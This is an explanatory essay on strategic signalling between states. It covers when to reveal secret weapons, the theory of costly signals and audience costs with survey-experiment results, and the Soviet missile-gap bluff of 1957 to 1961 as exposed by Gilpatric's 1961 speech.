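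### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

A state can sometimes avoid the choice, at least for a while, by disclosing what a capability does but hiding how it works, which is one form of selective revelation. Holmes suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships precisely from several hundred miles away while keeping the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret.

The United States did something like this with stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect on radar. In the early 1980s French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans allegedly used it to learn what Soviet agents were looking for and to feed them false information. Green and Long think this material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth was real without showing them how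 to defeat it.

A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth, which suggests the United States had not yet lost its advantage through the disclosure. The assessment is weaker evidence that deception preserved that advantage, since stealth was hard to counter anyway, and it does not show how far the aircraft deterred Moscow. Hiding how an aircraft avoids radar is also easier than hiding the weakness a cyber weapon exploits, because that weakness is in the enemy's own equipment, which the enemy can search.

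Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, goes further and argues that a state may want its rival to react. A version of the argument in War on the Rocks gives the unveiling of two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as an example of American success against the Soviet Union. A rival that spends heavily on defending its interior against a new bomber has less to spend on forces that could attack its neighbours. The state that revealed the bomber may benefit if the countermeasure costs the rival far more than the bomber cost to build.

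Mahnken proposes five questions for deciding whether to reveal a capability:

- How much does the rival think the capability matters?
- How will the rival's bureaucracy react?
- How quickly could the rival counter it?
- How much effort would that take?
- How soon could the revealing state take the next step in the competition?

The third and fourth questions correspond to Green and Long's concern with countermeasures, and the fifth is close to their concern with replaceability. The second is hard to answer because, as Mahnken acknowledges, the United States understands China and Russia less well today than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

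He also suggests revealing obsolete or failed projects to send rivals down a "dead end", and hinting at capabilities that don't exist. The main risk of these tricks is to later disclosures, because a rival that learns of them will be slower to believe the next genuine one. Mahnken himself advises Americans to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian weapons that seem too good to be true.

### Revealing in a crisis

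The political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little use in showing new weapons in peacetime, because they do most damage as a surprise in war. RAND researchers took a more favourable view of disclosure in 1987, describing how the United States had exploited Soviet fears of American technology through "deliberate capability revelation". *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a formal model to identify three reasons to reveal a secret capability during a crisis.

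A state may reveal a capability for three reasons. The first is to avoid having to move forces. If a rival is pressing a much stronger state because it misjudges the balance of power, a demonstration may correct the mistake more cheaply than sending warships, provided the rival notices and understands it. The second is to reduce risk when two states are about equally strong and one is gambling that the other will give way. The third is to make up for evidence of weakness. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons because its army's performance in Ukraine has lowered other countries' estimates of its strength.

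Jensen and colleagues illustrate these reasons mainly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so the reasons do not yet explain what states have done. The second reason is the weakest. A leader may be taking risks because of trouble at home, as the report suggests China's leader might, and learning about a new American weapon would not remove that trouble.

Revealing a weapon can still make sense in a crisis. If a countermeasure takes two years to build and the crisis will last two weeks, the rival must bargain while the weapon still works. The disclosure hurts the owner later, when the countermeasure is ready. So a state may sensibly hide a weapon for years and then reveal it when the stakes are high.

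### Weapons that a patch can cancel

Cyber weapons often lack this advantage. Many rely on a flaw in the target's software, and once the target finds the flaw, it may be able to close it with just a patch, a small change to the code. If A's advantage comes entirely from one such flaw, revealing it can return *p′* to 0.5 before the two sides have finished bargaining. The reported American methods for stopping North Korean missiles before launch are perishable in this way.

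Whether revealing a weapon is worth it depends more on how easily the state can replace it than on how powerful it is. A state with only one way into a rival's missile network has good reason to hide it, but a state with twenty can use one to prove its skill and keep the other nineteen, provided that they don't all depend on the same flaw and the rival's search for the first doesn't uncover the rest. But the rival can't tell from one demonstration how many remain.

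Some cyber operations influence a government because it doesn't know about them. In *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) model an attack inspired by Stuxnet, the computer virus used against Iran's nuclear programme. The hidden attack makes it harder for the target to judge its chance of success, which could lead it to give up a project that might have worked. Revealing the attack would remove that effect, since the target would learn that its failures might be due to sabotage rather than its engineers. The attack changes the target's decision without making a threat, so it works by deception rather than by deterrence or compellence.

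## Why is announcing a capability not enough?

A state that decides to reveal a weapon must still convince its rival that the weapon exists. Announcing it is the simplest way to try, but an announcement is cheap talk. If an announcement could win territory worth 10, states without the weapon would make one too, so the rival ignores all such announcements, including the true ones.

A statement with nothing to back it up can still inform the listener when the speaker has no reason to lie. For example, when two ships' captains radio each other about which side they will pass on, each can believe the other because both want to avoid a collision. Adversaries rarely have such a shared interest in telling the truth, so they can rarely rely on each other's statements alone.

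Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over one dispute, though easy to make, may later damage the whole relationship between two states. A government that cares little about the dispute therefore has a reason not to threaten, so a threat is evidence that the government cares. This argument is about intentions and applies less well to capabilities, because a state with no weapon may well accept a quarrel in order to seem to have one.

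### When does a cost separate the strong from the weak?

A costly signal is an act that a state without the claimed capability or resolve could not afford or perform. Let *V* be what a state gains if its rival believes it is strong. If the act costs a strong state *Cₛ* and a weak one *C_w*, only the strong state will perform it when

*Cₛ* < *V* < *C_w*.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the act is a missile test. A state with a working missile can stage the test for 4, while a state without one would have to spend 15 to fake it. The state with the missile gains 6 by testing. The other state would lose 5 by faking one, so it does nothing, and the rival can tell the two apart.

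If faking a test cost only 8, perhaps because foreign rockets had come on the market, a weak state would gain 2 by faking a test that the rival believed. A test would then no longer prove strength.

A test that can be faked may still be worth something. Suppose half of all states are strong, and the rival concedes in proportion to its confidence that a test is genuine. If every weak state faked a test, the rival would be 50 percent confident and concede 5, which is less than a fake costs, so some weak states don't fake one. In equilibrium, a quarter of weak states fake a test. Four out of five tests are then genuine, and the rival concedes 8, which equals the cost of faking. A strong state now gains 4 instead of 6.

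The strong state could do better with a more demanding test. If a test that is 30 percent larger costs both states 30 percent more, it would cost the strong state 5.2 and the weak one 10.4. The weak state would stop faking because the test would cost more than the prize of 10, and the strong state would gain 4.8. But if testing cost both states the same and they valued the prize equally, no test would deter the weak state without also deterring the strong one.

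The strong state's cost, *Cₛ*, also includes whatever it loses by showing the weapon. If the risk of a countermeasure raised *Cₛ* from 4 to 12, neither state would test.

### Ways to pay for a show of resolve

States can also differ in how much they want the prize. If a province is worth 10 to one government and 3 to another, only the first has reason to take an action that costs 5 to get it, so taking that action reveals how much a government values the province. Costly signals of resolve work this way, and most research on costly signals is about resolve.

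Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that cannot be recovered, for example on moving troops. A leader ties hands by raising the penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public threat and so risking audience costs, the political damage from retreating. A leader who ties hands loses nothing if the rival never issues a challenge. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but tying hands carries a greater risk of war because it makes retreat harder if the rival challenges anyway.

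Real acts often cost a government money whether or not it fights, and also make fighting more attractive to it. For example, Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a government has to pay for mobilising its army either way, but that mobilising also improves its chance of winning. Once a model allows for both effects, some bluffing becomes possible.

The political scientist Kai Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) describes the other two combinations.

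| | Same cost whether or not the state carries out its threat | Cost depends on whether it does |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Instalment costs are future payments that a state takes on, such as the cost of running a nuclear base in an ally's country. By Quek's rough estimate, running one such base costs the United States about $260 million a year, while building the specialised storage at all its European bases cost $384 million in total. The weakness of instalment costs is that a state may stop paying.

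Reducible costs are those a state incurs now but can partly recover if it fights. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation would be a nuisance if peace held but would reduce American losses in a war. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just before he decided to write his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also just learned that American forces were on high alert and that, according to an American journalist, an attack on Cuba was close, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced his decision.

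Quek thinks these two kinds of cost help to explain why governments regularly send signals that a sceptical rival should discount, a puzzle the American political scientist Robert Jervis raised in 1970. Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, cost little and did little for the American military position. But they included a programme of fallout shelters, which would have made a war less terrible for Americans and so made it easier to believe that Kennedy would fight one.

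### Proof of ability

Spending money on a weapon or preparing for war doesn't show that the weapon works. A government can spend heavily on a missile that never flies, so the spending proves only that it badly wants one. Fallout shelters are some evidence that a government is preparing for war, but not of what it could do to its enemy.

According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguished signals, which are easily made statements of intent, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. Snyder adds that scholars now usually call these cheap talk and costly signals.

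That translation misses that an index can take little effort for a state that has the capability. A chess grandmaster can prove her skill by beating a strong player in an afternoon, while a beginner can't do it no matter how much time or money she spends. In the inequality above, *Cₛ* is close to zero and *C_w* has no upper limit, so the act perfectly separates those who have the ability from those who don't, without anybody wasting money.

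But a feat proves only what the state has done. A country that explodes a nuclear device shows that it can build one. Its rivals still don't know whether the device fits on a missile, how many more the country has, or whether the government would use one over a border dispute.

States can also forge indices, as the imaginary country does when it builds only the computers and scenery of a doomsday machine. A rival can judge evidence by asking whether a state without the capability could have produced it. A parade of missiles is weak evidence because empty casings look the same from the street. A missile flight that the rival's own radar tracks to a distant target is much harder to fake.

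### Do people read costly signals as intended?

The theory assumes that the receiver works out why a weak state would not have sent the signal. Quek tested this assumption in experiments on sunk costs. He described them in his doctoral thesis (Quek (2013), *Rationalist Causes of War*) and later published them (Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*).

In his game, a signaller threatens to fight a receiver over a prize. A computer has made the signaller either resolved, meaning it always fights if confronted, or unresolved, meaning it never does. The receiver knows that the two types are equally likely. The table gives the signaller's points first.

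| | Receiver stays out | Receiver confronts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved signaller | 10, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Unresolved signaller | 3, 6 | 2, 10 |

The signaller can give up 2 points to send the threat, or send it without giving up any. An unresolved signaller should never give up the points, since it would end up with at most 1 point, and it gets at least 2 if it sends the threat without giving any up. A resolved signaller should give them up if this persuades the receiver to stay out, because it then keeps 8 points instead of 4. The receiver should therefore stay out if the signaller gave up points to send the threat, and confront if it didn't.

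| | Online, American adults | Laboratory, MIT students |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved signallers who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Unresolved signallers who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a costly threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

Signallers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, although at least half of those who were resolved did not pay. Online receivers hardly reacted. Student receivers reacted more and afterwards rated costly threats as clearly more believable, but with only 96 decisions, the difference in their behaviour could be chance.

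Forty-five percent of the online receivers confronted a costly threat, which was a mistake because confronting was worth 4 points on average and staying out was worth 6. Quek drew the threats from an earlier trial in which 9 of 15 resolved signallers and 3 of 15 unresolved ones had paid, so three out of four costly threats were genuine.

Quek calls this a sender-receiver gap. He suggests the receiver has the harder job, because the signaller knows its own type, while the receiver has to guess it and allow for deception. If the gap also exists between governments, a state may sacrifice a lot to send a signal and gain nothing from it.

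Quek's later experiments found a larger effect when the signal's cost was high. He asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the cost of its signal from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
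| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost helped only when it was reducible. It may have failed in the other three rows because a small signal suggests that the state would not bear the cost of a bigger one. The difference between the instalment ratings at costs of 0 and 10 could be chance. The rows are hard to compare because the ratings in the first column differ by more than a point even though the signal is free in all of them, so wording alone must have made that difference. The terms of the reducible signal were also unusually generous, since the country recovered its whole cost by fighting.

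These participants were ordinary Americans, and professionals may read signals better. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on decision makers from the Israeli parliament in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018). They found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how the decision makers judged resolve. But a survey answer is easier to shift than a decision with something at stake, as Quek's students showed.

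The gap may also be narrower for threats that tie a leader's hands. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who did nothing about an American base. In some versions, the leader had first threatened to remove it by force. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat, so they understood that backing down would hurt the leader politically. The threat also made them more likely to expect an attack. But the study compared a threat with silence, so it can't show how much of that effect came from the leader's political risk.

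Evidence about ability had a clearer effect in Quek's thesis. In one survey experiment, a country threatened to expel an intruder from disputed land. When participants read that the country had a strong military and had done this easily before, 90 percent of those who took a side believed the threat. That fell to 74 percent when they read that the intruder was the strong one and that expelling it had taken a major effort. In another experiment, Quek varied a country's costs of mobilising and of fighting. The cost of mobilising made no significant difference, but participants found a threat much more believable when fighting would cost little. People seem to judge a threat more by how easily the state could carry it out than by what it spent on sending the message. That would also explain why reducible costs worked well, since they make fighting cheaper.

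*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as real evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This is a problem for coercion, because the target must believe the assurance as well as the threat. A state that proves it has a formidable weapon may find it much harder to prove that it will keep its promise not to use it.

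People within a rival government can also interpret the same evidence differently. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational habits affect which evidence people find credible, so political leaders and their intelligence services may judge an adversary's intentions by different signs. A missile test could convince the analysts who tracked it but not their president.

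## What happened when the Soviet Union bluffed about its missiles?

Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet Union convinced much of the world that it was building a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry nuclear warheads from Soviet territory to the United States. Americans feared a Soviet lead, which they called the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviets had only four ICBM launchers. The case is a good test of what a state can gain by claiming a capability it lacks, because historians now know both what U.S. officials believed and roughly what the Soviets had.

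### Sputnik and the claim of mass production

The Soviet bluff began with a real missile. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the test site. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials knew that the missile existed, but not how many the Soviets were building.

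On 5 February 1959, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode.

The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. Its very cold fuel could not stay in the rocket for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. But they kept testing the first one, and test flights do not reveal how many missiles a state plans to build.

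### Why the American estimates were so high

In November 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States expected to have only 24 of its own by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers at a Moscow air show, and the US Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice. Forecasts soon rose to 500 bombers, roughly the number the Air Force thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States. CIA economists worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. The bomber forecast collapsed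 just as the Soviets launched Sputnik, and according to Kaplan the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles instead.

Khrushchev was therefore boasting to people who already expected a huge Soviet force, and some of them had reasons to want high estimates. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each thought the Soviets would have in mid-1961. The figures come from Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the September 1961 estimate, whose joint figure is for that month.

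| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

There were signs of a bluff long before the estimates fell. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25 by late August. In the spring of 1960, a working group examined about 95 possible Soviet ICBM sites and could confirm only the test range. One CIA analyst calculated that building a force of 500 ICBMs would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find such a workforce.

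The Americans still could not expose the bluff, because they had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union and could not prove that those areas held no missiles. President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 flights over the country for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. After the flights resumed, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its planned route included Plesetsk, where the Soviets were building an ICBM base. The shootdown ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

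The gap became an issue in that year's presidential election, when John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviets would be ahead in decisive weapons in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* criticises his numbers only mildly, since intelligence agencies had supplied estimates that they later lowered. It criticises him more for implying that a new president could change the situation. Day's *Of myths and missiles* adds that nobody had definitive proof against a large Soviet deployment until late 1961, so Kennedy could reasonably side with the Air Force during the campaign.

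### How the Americans found out

In August 1960 the first fully successful satellite in the secret Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Its photographs were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone was not proof, since he might have been wrong or part of a deception.

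In the summer of 1961 analysts identified ICBM bases in satellite photographs and saw that the bases closely resembled the launch sites at the test range. Now that they knew what to look for, they could begin to rule out other suspected locations. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

The new estimate of 21 September, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented. Later analysis put the true figures at 4 in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963, so the forecast was good but the estimate of the existing force was still too high.

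Some of Khrushchev's missile threat was real. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's European allies. Even the few ICBMs were a "grave threat" to a number of American cities, so the Soviet Union could still deter an attack on itself. But it could no longer pretend that it could destroy the American bombers and missiles that would strike back.

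### Gilpatric's speech

Washington now had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev what it knew. He was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and exposing his missile bluff might weaken the threat. But according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, doing so might also alarm the Soviets into building missiles faster, and it would show them how good American intelligence had become.

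The secret did not last. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. At a press conference on 11 October, Kennedy was asked whether he had done enough to convince the Soviets of American determination over Berlin. He described the growth of American forces but did not mention Soviet weakness.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, made the comparison ten days later in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he described how the speech was written. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Adam Yarmolinsky, an aide to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, wrote parts of it. Gilpatric and McNamara revised the draft, Secretary of State Dean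 Rusk made changes and cleared it, and Kennedy read it in advance.

The excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* list 600 American heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air, and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, including short-range ones. Gilpatric's central claim was that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much destructive power as the Soviets could use in striking first. He said an enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction".

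That comparison required an estimate of the size of the Soviet force. Gilpatric revealed the intelligence selectively, disclosing its conclusion but hiding its sources. He gave no number for Soviet missiles and did not mention satellites or Penkovsky. He said only that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had, so Gilpatric only had to show that Washington knew it too. His confident and correct statement was useful evidence of that, though a lucky guess would have looked the same. The administration also briefed its NATO allies and showed them pictures. Weapons and Warfare says these briefings were almost certain to reach Soviet intelligence. If they did, they gave Moscow better evidence than the speech.

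Having a deputy secretary give the speech probably helped to control the tone. He was senior enough for Moscow to treat his words as policy, but the same speech from Kennedy would have been a personal challenge to Khrushchev in the middle of a crisis. McNamara would have been an awkward choice because he had already embarrassed the White House, according to Gilpatric, by telling reporters that the gap favoured the United States. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that the two of them had reached that conclusion by February or March 1961.

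Gilpatric's speech was meant for audiences abroad as well as for Moscow. Murrow, the head of the government's overseas information agency, had warned Gilpatric and Bundy in a memorandum, *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability*, that many opinion leaders abroad thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union. Gilpatric was also trying to persuade NATO governments to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. He went to Europe straight after the speech and found that it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

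### What did the bluff win, and what did exposure stop?

Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin, an enclave inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to accept a settlement, but let the deadline pass when NATO held firm. In 1961 he threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have let the East Germans control Western access to the city.

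Khrushchev withdrew the deadline in this second ultimatum on 17 October, at a Communist Party congress in Moscow. Gilpatric's speech came four days later, so it could at most have made it harder for Khrushchev to renew the threat. Alsop's column, published three weeks before the withdrawal, may have contributed to it. The Berlin Wall, built in August, may also have contributed, because it stopped the flight of East Germans to the West and made a treaty less urgent.

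The failure of the first ultimatum is more revealing, because it came when Americans were most worried about Soviet missiles. The gap they feared was still a few years away. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators that the Soviets had about ten ICBMs ready to fire, and the United States had hundreds of bombers. Expecting to be weaker in three years gave the United States little reason to surrender Berlin while it was still strong. The bluff brought the Soviet Union prestige, and Khrushchev may have hoped it would also make the West more cautious, but it did not get him Berlin.

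Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, replied to Gilpatric on 23 October, telling the party congress that "the threat does not frighten us". He claimed that Soviet warheads ranged from 20 to 100 megatons, against 5 for American ones, and that the Soviets could deliver them anywhere.

A week later the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, so it was not a response to Gilpatric either, though Weapons and Warfare suggests that Kennedy's remarks on 11 October had goaded him. The explosion proved that Soviet scientists could build enormous bombs, but the doubt was about missiles, and no Soviet rocket could carry this bomb. The test's clearest effect was that Kennedy decided he could no longer put off preparing for American tests in the atmosphere.

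### The build-up the bluff provoked

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. It also sent medium-range missiles to Europe to reassure its allies. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of scholarship on the crisis, 60 Thor missiles went to Britain, 30 Jupiters to Italy and 15 Jupiters to Turkey.

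The United States did not cut these programmes to match the actual Soviet force when the bluff collapsed. The Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM, and later asked for 2,000. In November 1961, two months after the new estimate, the administration settled on a force of 1,200 ICBMs, which it cut to 1,000 in 1963. Weapons and Warfare says this was about 50 percent more than Kennedy and McNamara thought justified, but the fewest they could defend politically. After falsely claiming a lead, Khrushchev ended up much further behind than he might have been if he had said nothing. How much further is hard to say, because Sputnik and the missile tests would have frightened Americans even without his boasts.

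### Did exposure lead to the missiles in Cuba?

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some writers believe the Americans helped cause this by exposing his weakness. Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst who worked on Gilpatric's speech, later accepted some of the blame. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his memoir, he describes his part as "greasing the skids" toward the crisis.

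The CIA's internal study *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) says the Soviets could see by the autumn of 1961 that American leaders knew they were well ahead, meant to publicise the fact and intended to widen the gap. A Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable reported that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev was so worried about the balance of power that he resolved to correct it by the end of the year. His frustration over Germany and Berlin was the main reason.

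Soviet factories could not produce enough ICBMs in time at any price. But Khrushchev had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach most American cities from Cuba. The study calculated that 40 launchers there would increase the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States by more than half.

*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for RAND, compares what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could do. It treats Khrushchev's missile claims as a deliberate attempt to deceive the West for political gain. On this reading, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba to replace an imaginary capability with a real one after the deception had failed.

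Historians who later worked in Soviet archives, including Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), give more weight to Khrushchev's fear that the United States would invade Cuba. The CIA study had rejected the idea that he took such a risk merely to obtain an American promise not to invade. But his aim could have been to save a communist ally rather than to obtain a promise, and the missiles could serve that aim while also improving the nuclear balance. The Jupiters in Turkey seem to have mattered too. In April 1962 Malinovsky pointed out to Khrushchev that they could hit the Soviet Union in ten minutes, while missiles fired from Soviet territory took 25 minutes to reach the United States.

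The argument against blaming Gilpatric's speech is that Khrushchev would have been behind without it. He knew how few ICBMs he had, and he could read about American missile production in the newspapers. Once the speech exposed his weakness, he could no longer hide it by bluffing, which probably made a quick remedy more attractive. But the exposure cannot explain why he chose Cuba, or why he expected to get away with it. The CIA study attributes that expectation mainly to wishful thinking, encouraged by Kennedy's restraint over the Berlin Wall and during the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

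Keeping quiet would also have been risky. Khrushchev could have kept using imaginary missiles to press his demands in Berlin, and Kennedy would have had to face the next ultimatum with allies who thought the United States was losing.

The Soviet Union eventually built the force that Khrushchev had claimed. An American estimate published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, credited it with 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. Exposure of the bluff may have hastened the build-up, but Soviet leaders already wanted a large force. In the estimate of September 1961, a month before Gilpatric spoke, American analysts judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as they could get them.

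## Must a threat be public, or can it be made in private?

The Kennedy administration exposed Khrushchev's missile bluff in a public speech, although it could have told him privately through an ambassador. Many political scientists think a threat is easier to believe when voters and allies hear it too. This argument comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which introduced the idea of audience costs, the political damage from backing down from a public threat.

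### How audience costs could make a threat believable

In Fearon's model, each leader decides at every moment of a crisis whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers more the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

Suppose a leader gains 10 if a rival gives up some territory and 0 if the leader quietly drops the claim. War would be worth −2 to a leader with high resolve and −12 to one with low resolve. The table shows what each would do if the rival defied the threat.

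| Audience cost | High-resolve leader | Low-resolve leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Backs down (0) | Backs down (0) |
| 5 | Fights (−2) | Backs down (−5) |
| 15 | Fights (−2) | Fights (−12) |

Without an audience cost (the penalty for backing down from a public threat), both the high-resolve and the low-resolve leader would back down if the rival resisted, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat. With an audience cost of 5, only the high-resolve leader would carry it out. The low-resolve leader could still bluff, but would expect to gain from it only if the rival is more than one-third likely to give in.

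At 15, even the low-resolve leader would rather fight than retreat, so the threat has created resolve. This may frighten the rival into conceding. But if each side commits itself before noticing that the other has, they will fight a war neither wanted.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, sets out several assumptions on which the model depends. Two are that a leader has no other way to coerce the opponent and that a threat does not make it harder for the opponent to concede. Slantchev also points out that Fearon's best-known conclusion, that democracies make more credible threats, comes from a working hypothesis about which governments face the strongest audiences. The model does not distinguish democracies from dictatorships.

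### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments on Americans to test whether these costs exist. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out from the start. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out by force but did nothing when they carried on. The invasion went ahead either way, so any difference in approval came from the threat.

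About half of the participants disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, while about a third disapproved of the one who stayed out, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. Participants who disapproved said the president had been inconsistent, had damaged the country's credibility or was incompetent.

According to the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later objected that the experiment changes two things at once, because the second president has both threatened a war and broken his word. Voters who dislike threats may disapprove of him for the threat alone, and they would probably be even angrier if he carried it out. Their disapproval therefore discourages him from making threats without giving him a reason to stand by one he has made.

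A leader deciding whether to retreat must also weigh the political damage from retreating against the damage from fighting. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. They found that a president could make backing down very damaging politically, but that voters also took cues from the political parties. In another experiment, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president could point to new information that made retreat sensible.

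### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Survey participants are told about the broken promise, but real voters may not notice it, or may care more about whether the policy was wise. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined the crises since 1945 that looked most favourable to the theory, searching for leaders who had suffered for failing to carry out a threat. They found hardly any evidence of such audience costs.

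The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest case. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. British and French forces attacked but stopped within days, when the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain.

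British voters did not punish their prime minister, Anthony Eden, for this retreat. At the start of November, 44 percent thought military action was wrong and 37 percent thought it was right. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, stayed in office, and his approval rating rose.

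Eden's accountability to voters did not make Nasser take the ultimatum more seriously either. According to one of Nasser's advisers, film of a huge antiwar rally in London encouraged him to stay in the open instead of going into hiding to lead a guerrilla war. Snyder and Borghard think this better fits a rival theory by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, in which a democracy's threats are credible when the opposition party supports them. Britain's Labour Party loudly opposed the ultimatum.

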